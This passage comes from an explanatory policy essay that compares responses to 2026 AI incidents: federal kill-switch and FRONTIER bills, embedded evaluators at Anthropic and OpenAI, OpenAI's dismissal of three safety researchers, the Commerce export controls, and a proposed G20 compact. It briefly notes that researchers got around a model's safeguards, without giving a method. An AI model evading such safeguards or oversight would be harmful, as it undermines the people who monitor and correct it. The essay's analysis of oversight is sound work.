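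A single national standard would spare companies from following different rules in each state. But if Commerce later enforced the federal rules weakly, as financial regulators have sometimes done after a crisis, states could not adopt stronger rules of their own.

Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones but wants the federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed. On November 19 Trahan published an outline for changing the FRONTIER Act in this way, but no new bill text. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were concerned about this kind of automated research.

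Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a version with a federal minimum more likely to reach a vote. They would still need some Republican support to get past a Senate filibuster, and more to override a veto.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies can act faster than Congress. In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and by mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to carry out that promise.

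Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given this access to six METR staff. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay could mean that a warning appears only after OpenAI has released the model.

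The comparison with bank examiners is only partly accurate because METR lacks their authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order changes, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. No law in force requires either company to admit embedded evaluators, so each could let the arrangement end. Doing so after a critical report would probably damage a company's reputation, but the company might accept that to protect an important release.

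Embedded evaluators could still have helped with the incidents of 2026. Anthropic found its three incidents by reading old test records, and an evaluator with access to those records could have found them months earlier. That access would depend on the scope of the arrangement, since an evaluator invited to study one finished model might never see the tests of another.

METR works inside both companies, so it may notice that one has solved a safety problem that the other still has. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations shares such lessons among nuclear plants, but competing AI companies may forbid METR from doing the same.

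### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On October 9, after the promise of embedded evaluators but before its first agreements with them, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

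The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

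Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can mishandle confidential information while raising a legitimate concern. Outsiders cannot judge the accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Whoever is right, the dispute could make embedded evaluators less effective. They depend on employees to tell them which records to request and which results look wrong, and employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say will probably say less.

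OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators. A law could go further by protecting employees who report safety concerns. Obernolte has proposed such a law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with Lieu as a cosponsor. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill has been in a House committee since May 2025 and that the committee has not yet held a session to amend and vote on it.

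### The June order against Anthropic

On June 12, a month before the Hugging Face breach, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to withdraw both models for all users. Commerce lifted the controls later that month.

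The episode showed that Commerce can take a model off the market within days under export law, which it also uses to control chips. Klonick recounts that Alan Rozenshtein, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, argued that export controls already amount to a kill switch, with serious due-process problems. Export law was written to keep goods and technology from foreign buyers, and it gives an American developer no clear safety standard to meet before its model can return to the market.

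The administration calls its model-testing system voluntary. A June executive order called for a framework in which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But companies have seen the Commerce Department shut off a rival's models, so they have good reason to treat government requests as mandatory. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 when officials asked. For this reason, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

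As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Some secrecy may be justified, since explaining a model's weakness could help people exploit it. But without published criteria, companies cannot know what would satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot check whether it treats competitors equally.

The FRONTIER Act would partly settle the dispute by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would have to give written reasons for a final order and publish the order, with redactions where necessary. However, the Act would limit only actions that rest substantially on that kind of risk. An administration could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping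 a useful technology from a rival.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international response on November 30. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to a statement from his office.

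The proposal meets some of the conditions that helped governments agree after Chernobyl. The G20 already brings the main countries together, and the Hugging Face breach is a recent example of an AI incident that harmed an outside organization. A duty to share information about incidents would also be less demanding than inspections. But the G20 has no inspectors and cannot force its members to comply. Like the Chernobyl conventions, a compact might therefore improve warnings without limiting what anyone builds.

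Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could help Britain avoid rules that conflict with other countries', but Britain would then enter the talks without a working system to offer as a model.

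### How long the responses might last

The table applies the six questions about lasting powers to each response. The ratings are rough and assume that Congress passes both bills as introduced and that the compact follows Burnham's outline.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Embedded evaluators | June export controls | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but critics dispute this use | Probably not |
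| Own money and staff? | No | Partly | Own staff, but access depends on the company | No | None proposed |
| Automatic trigger? | For reports only | For reports and verifiers' alerts | No | No | No |
| Routine use? | Reports, but not orders | Yes | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Influential beneficiary? | Few | Licensed verifiers | The companies, while it helps their reputation | The administration | Unclear |
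| Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach? | Probably not | Yes for reporting, doubtful for an order | Possibly | No | Possibly, through disclosure |

The FRONTIER Act does best, mainly because verifiers would use its powers all the time and earn their living from them. They would have a strong reason to resist repeal, but also a reason to keep their clients happy, so the checks could survive but become less strict. The Act's funding is weaker than it first appears, because the fees it would charge developers cover only the cost of a public register. The officials who license verifiers would depend on Congress for money.

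DHS would rarely use the Kill Switch Act's emergency power, and no industry would depend on it. The power could still survive, because keeping it in law takes little effort. The greater danger is that officials would be out of practice when they needed it, as many governments are with chemical weapons challenge inspections. Regular drills in which companies show DHS that they can shut a system down would help. The bill requires companies to maintain this ability but does not require drills.

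Embedded evaluators are already at work, unlike the oversight proposed in either bill. This arrangement is also the easiest to undo, because it depends on two competing companies. If one restricted its evaluators without losing customers, the other would have less reason to keep its own. A law like the FRONTIER Act could prevent this by requiring both companies to admit a verifier.

The June export controls score poorly, but the power behind them may outlast the other responses. It rests on existing law, so a president can use it again without a new vote, and few presidents give up such a power. Congress could restrict it through the FRONTIER Act, but only if the president signed the bill or Congress overrode a veto. Either bill will expire if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, almost six months after the breach, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
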